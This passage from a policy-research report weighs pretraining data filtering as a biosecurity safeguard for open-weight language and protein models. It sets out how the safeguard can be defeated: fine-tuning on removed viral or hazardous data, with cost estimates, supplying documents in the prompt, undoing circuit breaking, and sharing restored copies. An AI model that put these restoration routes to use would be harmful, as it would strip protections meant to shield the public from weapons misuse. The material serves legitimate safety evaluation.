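Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. When they instead applied unlearning to the filtered model after pretraining, it needed only 150,000 tokens. Active suppression during pretraining did little extra damage to general ability, although the model lost somewhat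 more knowledge of biology than with filtering alone. On medical question tests, however, its advantage over filtering individual tokens had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

### How far the results extend

All these tests measure knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need from a model in a weapons project. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP does not directly test whether a model can help with such a project, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. A filtered model might fail a question about a particular virus but still help someone work out why an experiment failed. Claude Opus 4's results showed a similar split between weapons questions and practical virology. A low WMDP score is therefore better evidence that a model lacks certain facts than that it would be useless to an attacker.

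The models were also less capable than other open-weight models of similar size, handled only text, and had no training as assistants. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP questions, and used the rest of its computing budget for more filtering experiments. A more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from the general science it had learned.

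The evidence on whether filtering keeps working in larger models is mixed. Rathi and Radford estimated an encouraging 7,000-fold slowdown, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown also measures how far a filtered model falls behind before anyone tampers with it, not how hard it is to retrain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, ordinary filtering became no harder to undo as models grew, with the smallest model needing about 130,000 tokens to recover and the largest about 100,000. Both findings could be true if a larger model loses more from filtering but also learns faster from each new document.

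Even for small models, the tests can show only that filtering withstood the attacks the researchers tried, and someone else may find a better attack. The researchers also used WMDP as their definition of hazardous knowledge, so they avoided the difficult question of where useful biology ends and dangerous biology begins. A company that filters a commercial model has to decide that for itself.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a crime, without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so removing that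 part has more effect. If they are right, filtering can limit what a model can explain but not its willingness to cause harm.

How well filtering works may also depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite an ineffective filter for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so good results in one experiment do not guarantee that another developer's filter will work.

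### Moving protection to before release

If the protections that a developer adds before publishing the weights are the most durable, the developer should also change its rules for deciding what is safe to release. Tse and colleagues make this argument in their November 2026 framework. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the company that develops the GLM models.

Tse and colleagues adapted their framework from an earlier one that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. The earlier framework relied on deployment safeguards for models that were risky but still acceptable to deploy. For open-weight models, the burden therefore moves "upstream to pre-training" and outward to the platforms and companies that distribute and adapt the model. Tse and colleagues consider training-data curation the leading option before training, because nobody can reactivate a capability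 that a model never learned, but they do not think it is enough alone.

They also say that models trained on filtered data resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of unrelated abilities. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than their three citations suggest, because one of them is the work on toxic text, whose models did not consistently outlast unfiltered ones in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. The claim is better supported for scientific knowledge than for harmful behaviour in general.

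Their other main proposal concerns risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must add protections or hold back a release. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one. A host can judge its model with refusal training, monitoring and other safeguards in place, but a developer of open weights has to consider the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after fine-tuning. They cite research showing that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger. An open release also reaches everyone at once, including well-funded expert teams, and the developer cannot choose who gets access.

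This way of judging models makes filtering much more valuable to a developer of open weights. Refusal training does little to reduce what an attacker can extract, though it may make a model look safer as released. Filtering that withstands fine-tuning could keep a model below a risk threshold it would otherwise cross, and so give the developer more freedom to release it. Under the framework, a developer can publish the weights of a model in the green zone, should restrict or stage the release of one in the yellow zone, and should not release one in the red zone until evaluating it again.

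Tse and colleagues recognize that open weights also help defenders, who can adapt models to their own needs and respond faster to attacks. Their framework therefore weighs the risk of a release against society's capacity to withstand it. Thresholds could rise over time if shared safety work improves. Developers should also consider marginal risk. A model much less capable than the leading hosted models needs only light checks, while one that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing.

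Z.AI publishes open weights, so it has an interest in rules that permit such releases, but stricter thresholds would also constrain its own models. The proposal's main weakness is that it gives no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be. A developer would need to estimate how much dangerous capability its filter keeps out of a model even after a determined attack. Published experiments provide little basis for that estimate for models as large as those companies now release.

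## The case that filtering does not secure open weights either

Kyle O'Brien, whose *Deep Ignorance* experiment supplies much of the evidence for filtering open-weight models, wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering alone cannot make them safe. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model on the missing material or paste it into a prompt. He worried that his paper was too optimistic because it concentrated on what filtering could achieve. He now thinks it should have stressed that filtering stops a model from learning a subject but is not enough once an attacker has the weights.

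Jerry Wei objected that a company hosting its own model has better safeguards than filtering. O'Brien's objection is more awkward for supporters of filtering because it applies to open-weight models, which lack those safeguards and which supporters say need filtering most.

### Why O'Brien changed his mind

O'Brien and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning raised their filtered models' hazard scores. They had also found that none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. O'Brien later changed his view of how much such attacks matter, but he did not withdraw any results.

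In summer 2025 he had assumed that a model would offer little to an attacker who already had the right documents, or a search tool to find them, because the attacker could read them directly. Retraining a filtered model would therefore take a lot of work for a small gain. He now thinks he based this on the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026 he had Claude agents running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to code. If a model can do the work and not just explain it, people who already have the information still benefit from the model, so restoring its missing knowledge becomes more worthwhile.

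His example comes from programming, where an agent can do nearly the whole job on a computer. A weapons project also needs laboratory work, so the gain there may be smaller. But the trial of Claude Opus 4 also supports his point, since participants with the model wrote much better plans than those with only the internet.

O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. In his view, a robust safeguard would keep an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject even when someone tries to teach it, and from reasoning about the subject when the material is in the prompt. Nobody knows how to build such a model. He thinks it will take new science, not just known methods applied on a larger scale. He wants developers to invest heavily in tamper-resistant methods immediately, and complains that they have only just begun to try filtering, the simplest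 approach. He values open weights for outside safety research and is not arguing against them.

O'Brien also fears that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. One reader replied that open-weight developers had said little about filtering, and the main example in the discussion was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how common the mistake is, but his technical claim doesn't depend on it.

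### Restoring what a protein model never learned

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues (October 2026), tests that claim on models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. It uses the design of ESM-2, a popular protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During training, the model learns to guess hidden letters from the rest of the string. The trained model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds.

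Developers usually release biological models with open weights, and the developers of at least two, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have left out virus data as a safeguard. To test this safeguard, Maiwald and colleagues trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens from a database of nearly 50 million protein sequences. They compared unfiltered models with models trained under four progressively narrower filters, but used only the two broadest filters for the largest model.

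| Filter | What it removes | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and close relatives of them in other organisms | 4.8% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

As the researchers intended, the filters made models worse at predicting viral proteins while hardly changing their predictions for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins was greater in larger models. The team scored mutation predictions by how closely their ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. With the tier 1 filter it rose by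 only 0.071, so the filter removed nearly two-thirds of the gain from using a larger model. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23.

However, the results behind these averages varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest tier 1 model's loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model's mutation predictions had got worse. For the family that includes influenza, mutation predictions barely changed. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do little about a particular virus of concern.

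The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins it had removed, and models of every size recovered almost all of the lost performance. The restored models became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral proteins. After the team trained the largest restored model and the unfiltered model in the same way to predict mutations, their scores on viral proteins differed by only 0.001.

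Even when the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its mutation predictions for viruses improved enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, less closely related to the training data, it closed 33% of the gap. Some of this was general improvement at the task, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia restored nothing, but Wikipedia is much further from virology than non-viral proteins are from viral ones. A company that adapts a filtered model to a related science may therefore recover part of what the filter removed.

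### What restoration costs

Maiwald and colleagues priced the recovery in hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip that companies commonly rent for AI training. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, and the team assumed that training would achieve 34% of that:

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour

Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 to 20 hours on one chip. At $4 an hour, that costs about $47 to $79. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The rest of the table uses the same conversion for their other results.

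| Model size (parameters) | Restoring predictions of viral sequences | Restoring predictions of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 5,700 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the same prices, that would cost around $19,000. Restoring the missing knowledge cost less than half a percent of that. An attacker who starts from the filtered model therefore saves almost the whole cost of building one.

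Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that attacking *Deep Ignorance*'s 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost $50. O'Brien's team had needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips for four fine-tuning runs, or about 8.5 chip-hours per run. Maiwald's team rounded this up to about 10 and assumed a price of $5 per chip-hour.

Fully reversing the safeguard would cost more than $50, which is the price of the longest attack O'Brien's team tried. Their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when that attack ended. Nobody has measured how much more full restoration would cost, but even if it cost a hundred times as much, a $5,000 bill would stop few organised groups.

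### Whether larger models are harder to restore

These are small models by current standards, so it matters whether restoration gets harder as models grow, and the experiments disagree. Rathi and Radford, who filtered medicine out of the English text used to train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite.

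Rathi and Radford's token filter was also more precise than most. They first labeled the medical tokens in a sample of text, using a tool that interprets another model's internal activations. They then trained a classifier that needed much less compute on those labels and ran it over the whole training set. In the documents that their whole-document filter would have discarded, only about half the tokens were medical.

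Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When one was asked how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The 7,000-fold slowdown reported earlier means their best filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, produced only about a 30-fold slowdown.

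The difference between the methods was also large when Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical papers. They counted how much text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one, and compared it with a model that had gone through unlearning:

| Method | Text needed to recover, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Replacing medical tokens with a blank placeholder | 13 times as much |
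| Letting the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them | 3 times as much |
| Removing whole medical documents | 1.5 times as much |

The roughly tenfold advantage over unlearning therefore applies to the most thorough version of token filtering. Removing whole documents was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning, a much weaker result than O'Brien's team got with the same general approach. The two teams used different subjects, measures and unlearning methods, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that a developer can't assume its own filter will be as durable as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

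Both Maiwald's team and Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts. They disagree about recovery, perhaps partly because Rathi and Radford increased pretraining text in proportion to model size, while Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount. Suppose a model ten times larger needs twice as much text to recover. The recovery text, as a share of pretraining text, would then be a fifth of the smaller model's share in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but double it in Maiwald's.

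This is probably not the full explanation, because larger models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment did not need more text to recover, even in absolute terms. Proteins and English text may behave differently.

The protein results are also weaker evidence of growing resistance than the rising retraining costs make them appear. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, needs 4.1 times as much computing per token as the next largest, with 650 million, so it costs more to retrain even on the same amount of data. For predicting viral sequences, dividing the largest model's cost of 14 to 24 by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9. That range includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the largest model may not have needed any more data. For mutations, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 1.7, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the smaller model, so the amount of data probably did rise. The team trained only one model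 for each combination of size and filter, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford are more cautious. They warn that the encouraging trend they found could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt. They want tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters and do not think filtering should ever be the only safeguard.

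### What the filter on Evo 2 left behind

Those experiments used models the researchers had built for the purpose. Evo 2 is a published model trained on DNA, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well this worked. The lead author is Boyi Wei, not Anthropic's Jerry Wei.

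The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses and tested it on a species they had held back. After less than an hour of training on one H100, it predicted that species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. The fine-tuning data for this test included close relatives from the same genus. When they held back a whole genus, the model improved much less in one case and not significantly in the other, even after longer training.

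Evo 2 also became better at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. About 29 hours of H100 time, or $116 at $4 an hour, raised its score from 0.034 to 0.164. The team got almost the same score, 0.159, from the unaltered model by attaching a linear probe to its activations, the same kind of simple tool that Anthropic uses to detect harmful exchanges. This suggests that Evo 2 had learned some relevant information from the genomes its developers left in, although its ordinary output did not reveal it.

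That result shows that the filter was easy to undo, but it does not show that undoing it was dangerous. The same probe on a general language model that had not trained on DNA sequences reached about 0.10, so much of the score may not reflect anything Evo 2 had learned about viruses. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues make the same point about another fine-tuning study of Evo 2, by James Black and colleagues. A score of 0.16 is also low. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, say that Evo 2's predictions are too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise them easily today.

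### Data, skill and the size of the model

A supporter of filtering can reply that an attacker needs data and skill as well as $50 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for *Deep Ignorance* assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

The need for data hinders attackers more in some subjects than in others. Most viral protein sequences are public, so anyone can assemble the dataset that restored the protein models. To restore a language model, an attacker has to find and select documents about weapons. O'Brien's team avoided this work by using the papers it had used to build its filter. A person who doesn't know the field might choose worse material and recover less of the knowledge. But much of what a broad filter removes is ordinary published science, which a trained biologist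 could collect without much difficulty.

Restricting the data could raise this barrier. The protein models did not readily learn about one viral family from others, and Evo 2 generalised well only to close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to control access to data on the most dangerous pathogens. Such controls would also have to cover those pathogens' close relatives, and they would do little about data people have already downloaded.

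The need for skill is a barrier today, but it is likely to shrink. O'Brien already has AI agents run training experiments for him. A hosted agent might refuse to help restore knowledge of weapons if it recognised the purpose, but much fine-tuning work looks the same whatever the subject.

Size may be the best reason to doubt that the prices for attacking small models apply to leading open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk of malicious modification to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A rough calculation partly supports them. If the cost of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model rose in proportion to size, the same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $7,000. If the larger model also needed a hundred times as much data, the attack would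 cost about $700,000. Either figure could be badly wrong, because no one has published such a test at that size. But the higher one would rule out most individuals, though not a company, a rich criminal group or a state.

Finally, all these experiments restored test scores, but test scores are a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a weapons project, whether it is filtered or restored. This weakens the cases for and against filtering equally.

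### Why one restored copy may be enough

The reply about data, skill and size assumes that every attacker has to restore the model personally. In fact, someone else can do it and share the result. To assess who could misuse an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

| Type of actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools |
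| Skilled developers | Modify a model with public tools and a single machine |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to the original developer's |

A professional team or a well-resourced actor can alter a model and publish the new version, which ordinary users can then download and run. The difficulty of restoring filtered knowledge therefore protects the public only if nobody who is able to restore it publishes the resulting model.

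That condition is hard to meet when many groups are capable of restoring the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups could do it, and that each independently had a 2% chance of restoring the model and publishing the result. The chance of at least one published copy would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That copy would raise *r*, the chance that a filtered model still provides the help an attacker wants, to nearly 100% for anyone who could find and run it.

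Casper and colleagues found thousands of models with disabled safeguards in circulation. These are an imperfect precedent for people retraining filtered models on hazardous material and releasing them. Many people find refusals annoying and remove them for harmless reasons, but few have a reason to gather material on weapons, train a model on it and publish the result. Someone who did so would also attract more attention than someone who published a model that uses profanity.

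Dual-use knowledge makes the precedent more relevant, though. If a filter removes much of virology, vaccine researchers have a good reason to put it back, and they may publish their improved model for colleagues. Without intending harm, they would restore the knowledge that the filter was meant to withhold. A narrow filter gives legitimate users less reason to do this, but leaves more of the useful science for an attacker to build on.

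A restored copy still has to reach people who would misuse it, and takedowns and hardware costs would slow its spread. Filtering can also delay the first restored copy, which gives governments and defenders some time to prepare. These benefits are much smaller than those of a model that nobody can teach the subject.

Tse and colleagues accept most of this but still support filtering. Another reason they give for combining it with other protections is that researchers have not established which training material produces which capabilities.

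### What stronger tamper resistance would require

Maiwald and colleagues describe one candidate for the better methods O'Brien demands. A model is trained to store dangerous knowledge in a small, separate part of its weights. The developer can then delete that part before releasing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users. This could reduce the loss to legitimate science. But the public version would lack the knowledge much as a filtered model does, so an attacker could presumably still teach it that knowledge again.

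It is also hard to know when a method has succeeded. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the missing knowledge. They also argue that removing knowledge can be useful but cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Glarou and Jaggi's method, which pushes a model away from the filtered subject during pretraining, is closer to what O'Brien wants. Its advantage over ordinary filtering grew with model size. Restoring the filtered knowledge took about 3 times as much retraining text as it did after ordinary filtering for their smallest model, and 20 times as much for their largest. If that trend continued, the advantage could matter a great deal for models hundreds of times larger.

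The absolute amounts are still tiny. The 2.09 million tokens that their largest protected model needed to recover are about 0.01% of its original training data. At the prices Maiwald's team assumed, the method raised the computing cost of an attack from about a fifth of a cent to four cents. A real attacker would face more work than this, because they need facts and not just better predictions of medical text. But Glarou and Jaggi aim only to make relearning more expensive, and every method they tested eventually failed.

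The method also makes the filter's mistakes more harmful. If a classifier wrongly flags a useful document, ordinary filtering only leaves it out of training. Glarou and Jaggi's method may also train the model to be worse at predicting it.

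## Whether search and tools make missing knowledge irrelevant

Most of the text that a pretraining filter removes came from the public web, so a model with web search can often find it. Jerry Wei gave this as a reason not to filter Claude, and Kyle O'Brien now gives it as a reason not to rely on filtering in open-weight models. How much the missing knowledge matters depends on how well the model can use text it has just read, and on how much it then helps a person who could have read the same text.

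### Giving a filtered model the missing document

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first point with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write from the abstracts of 1,000 hazard-related biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could already answer and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model with a closed-book prompt, which contained only the question and the possible answers, and an open-book prompt, which also contained the abstract.

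The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book test. A small gap remained, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

They compare the open-book test to a search that always returns the right page. Real searches also return misleading and contradictory pages, and a model that knows little about a field may not know what to look for. A weapons project would also require combining many documents over a long period, which is harder than finding one answer in a paragraph. The test therefore shows that filtering leaves a model's reading ability intact, but it doesn't show that looking things up fully replaces remembering them. However, the tested models were small and had no training as assistants, and current models are much better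 at finding and using documents.

Supplying a document also avoids the need for training data, which may be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. Someone who wants one answer needs only a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and they note that the WMDP papers and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

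### What circuit breaking adds

Circuit breaking can interfere with supplied information as well as remembered information. The method adds small sets of adjustable weights to several layers of a finished model and trains them with two aims. On harmless text, the model's activations should stay as they were. On hazardous text, they should point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match:

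cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

Here *h* is the list of activations that a hazardous passage produces before this training, and *h′* is the list it produces afterwards. A value of 1 means the direction has not changed. The training pushes the value towards 0, which leaves little that the later layers can use.

Circuit breaking takes effect whenever the model processes the subject, whether the information came from its weights or from the prompt. On the open-book test, filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even though the abstract was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a variant with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withhold unwanted answers while an automated attacker disturbs its activations to bring them out.

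EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists scores for the combinations on tests where the prompt contained no documents:

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple-choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |
| Strong filter and the adversarial variant | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% |
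| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Weak filter and the adversarial variant | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% |

After filtering, the models still did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking brought their scores down almost to chance. Circuit breaking also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 4 points, more than filtering had. The adversarial variant lowered MMLU scores by only a little over 1 point but left the other multiple-choice scores somewhat higher.

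The combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract with the question, as did every other defence they tested. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and filtering can't help because the answer is in the prompt. An attacker may not need hazardous text for the fine-tuning, since ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model.

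A host doesn't have to let users fine-tune, so circuit breaking could last much longer on a hosted model. But it would also stop a vaccine researcher from getting help with a paper they had pasted in.

### Models that search for themselves

In the open-book test, the researchers chose the document, whereas an agent decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again. The *Deep Ignorance* models could not do this well because, as EleutherAI explains, they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves. There seems to be no published test of a filtered model working as an agent, which is a serious gap because many people now use models this way.

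The closest evidence comes from a study of unlearning, *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study suppressed facts about public figures and the contents of copyrighted books in small Qwen models, then gave the models tools such as web search. The scores below are for a 4-billion-parameter model and one unlearning method. They measure roughly how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer about a public figure, so a lower score means more forgetting.

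| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After unlearning and training against looking up the facts | Not reported | 47.5 |

Without tools, the unlearned model scored 77% as high as the original, and with tools it scored 92% as high. On the test about books, unlearning reduced the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

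The last row of the table shows the result of a second stage of training. The model practised answering questions with simulated tools, and another language model graded each complete attempt. An attempt lost two points if the final answer revealed the forgotten fact, one point if the fact appeared earlier in the attempt, and half a point if the model searched for it without success. Declining safely earned one point. The model also earned points for answering other questions correctly, so it would not stop using its tools. This training removed most of what the tools had restored, but the model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

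These results probably overstate how much a search tool would restore in a model filtered for weapons knowledge. A fact about a celebrity is easy to look up, whereas practical laboratory knowledge is often spread over many papers or missing from them. An unlearned model, unlike a filtered one, may also still hold some of the suppressed knowledge. However, Chen and colleagues did not let their attacker retrain the model. Someone with the weights could try to reverse the second stage, as people already do with refusal training.

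### Redundant for a host, insufficient for open weights

A filtered model can look up what it lacks, so critics consider filtering redundant for a host, which can monitor its model's searches and answers. The same weakness makes filtering insufficient for open-weight models. Someone running one privately chooses its tools and can supply documents from their own disk, so no host sees the queries and there may be no search company to notice them either.

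The invented numbers used earlier show how one fact can support both conclusions. In that example, an attacker had a 5% chance of getting past a host's other safeguards, and a filtered model had a 60% chance of still providing the help. Suppose search tools raise that 60% to 95%. On the hosted model, the filter now reduces the chance of misuse from 5% to 4.75%, which may not be worth any loss of useful science. On the privately run model, it reduces the chance from 100% to 95%, which is a larger reduction but leaves nearly all of the danger.

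The conclusion about hosted models is less certain than this calculation implies, because the two safeguards may not be independent. A filtered model has to get hazardous information from a search or a pasted document, which leaves a record that a classifier can check. An unfiltered model can answer from memory, so the classifier has only the request and the answer to check. Filtering might therefore make misuse easier to detect, although nobody seems to have measured this.

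Filtering could also help a host control who gets access to dual-use knowledge. In another footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such knowledge in a separate database and connect its model to it only for trusted users. Updating a database is easier than retraining a model, and the company could withdraw a user's access at any time. An untrusted user could still find the material elsewhere and paste it in. Rathi and Radford suggest a two-model arrangement like O'Brien's plan for registered biologists. They concede that with dual-use information, developers care more about what a model does for its users than about what knowledge it contains.

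### Whether the model adds anything to the search

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues predicted "limited uplift" from a model with a search tool, because a person could use the same tool without the model. The open-book test can't show whether they were right, because its questions were meant to be trivial for any non-expert with the abstract, and such a person would hardly need a model.

O'Brien has since rejected this reasoning. His own experience with agents is anecdotal, but several trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, which is close to the comparison in the footnote.

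*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The footnote's assumption looks wrong for this kind of work.

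The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. If the person is less capable than the model, letting an agent do more of the task could increase the uplift further, as O'Brien argues. Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That result matters for critics of filtering, who rely on such safeguards to control what a model looks up. However, safeguards aimed at weapons may deliberately allow more general questions.

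The evidence from laboratories is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model parts of a virology workflow. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models with their safety classifiers turned off. Across the tasks, the group with models did an estimated 1.42 times as well, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even hindered people. They clearly helped with growing cells, however. The footnote may have been closer to correct for physical work with the models of 2025, which were much less capable than those available now.

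People who already know biology matter more to O'Brien's argument, and there is some evidence about them too. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planning hazardous work scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

All these trials used unfiltered models, so some of the uplift came from what the models remembered. To find out how much a filter removes, researchers would need a third group with a filtered model that can search. If *I* is the average score with only the internet, *U* the score with an unfiltered model and *F* the score with a filtered one, the share of the uplift that survives filtering is:

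(F − I) / (U − I)

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, *I* was 25% and *U* was 63%. If a filtered version had produced a score of 50% (an invented figure), about two-thirds of the uplift would have remained. Developers would learn far more from a trial like this than from another multiple-choice test, but they would need a filtered model good enough to be worth using.

### Working out what the filter removed

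A capable model might also reconstruct missing knowledge without looking it up. When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance*, one reader objected that a model that had never read about bombs might still design one from ordinary physics and chemistry if someone described the desired effect. The reader thought that preventing this would require removing those sciences from the training data altogether or weakening the model's ability to solve problems. They added that language models had so far been poor at such inventive work, though that is less reassuring now than it was in 2025.

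*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides direct evidence that models can infer facts that are not stated in their training data. A model fine-tuned on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities could name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. However, these were simple puzzles whose training data pointed repeatedly to one hidden fact, and the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complex problems.

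Evo 2 is a more realistic example. Wei and colleagues concluded from their probe that some of the filtered knowledge "was never truly gone". The effect was modest, but it suggests that a model can learn part of a filtered subject from related material.

The *Deep Ignorance* models showed little sign of such reconstruction, since their scores on the cloze questions stayed near chance. This is only weak evidence about current models, because the test didn't allow extended reasoning. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data a filter leaves in.

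A model can probably reconstruct missing knowledge more easily in some subjects than in others. It can calculate how much energy a reaction releases, but it can't deduce from general principles everything that biologists learned by experiment, such as which viral vectors work in non-dividing cells. It could propose a plausible answer, but someone would have to test it in a laboratory. Searching for published information is usually quicker and more reliable than reconstructing it. Reconstruction matters more for information that is not public, because it could weaken a policy of restricting access to the most dangerous data.

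## How much useful knowledge is lost, and who loses it

A filter that gives modest protection may still be worth using if legitimate users lose very little. Most users would probably lose little, but specialists in the filtered subject could lose a lot. A host can offer those specialists a different version of its model, while a developer of open weights usually has to choose one version for everyone.

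### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in filtering text about CBRN weapons out of training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They described the models as medium-sized but didn't give a parameter count.

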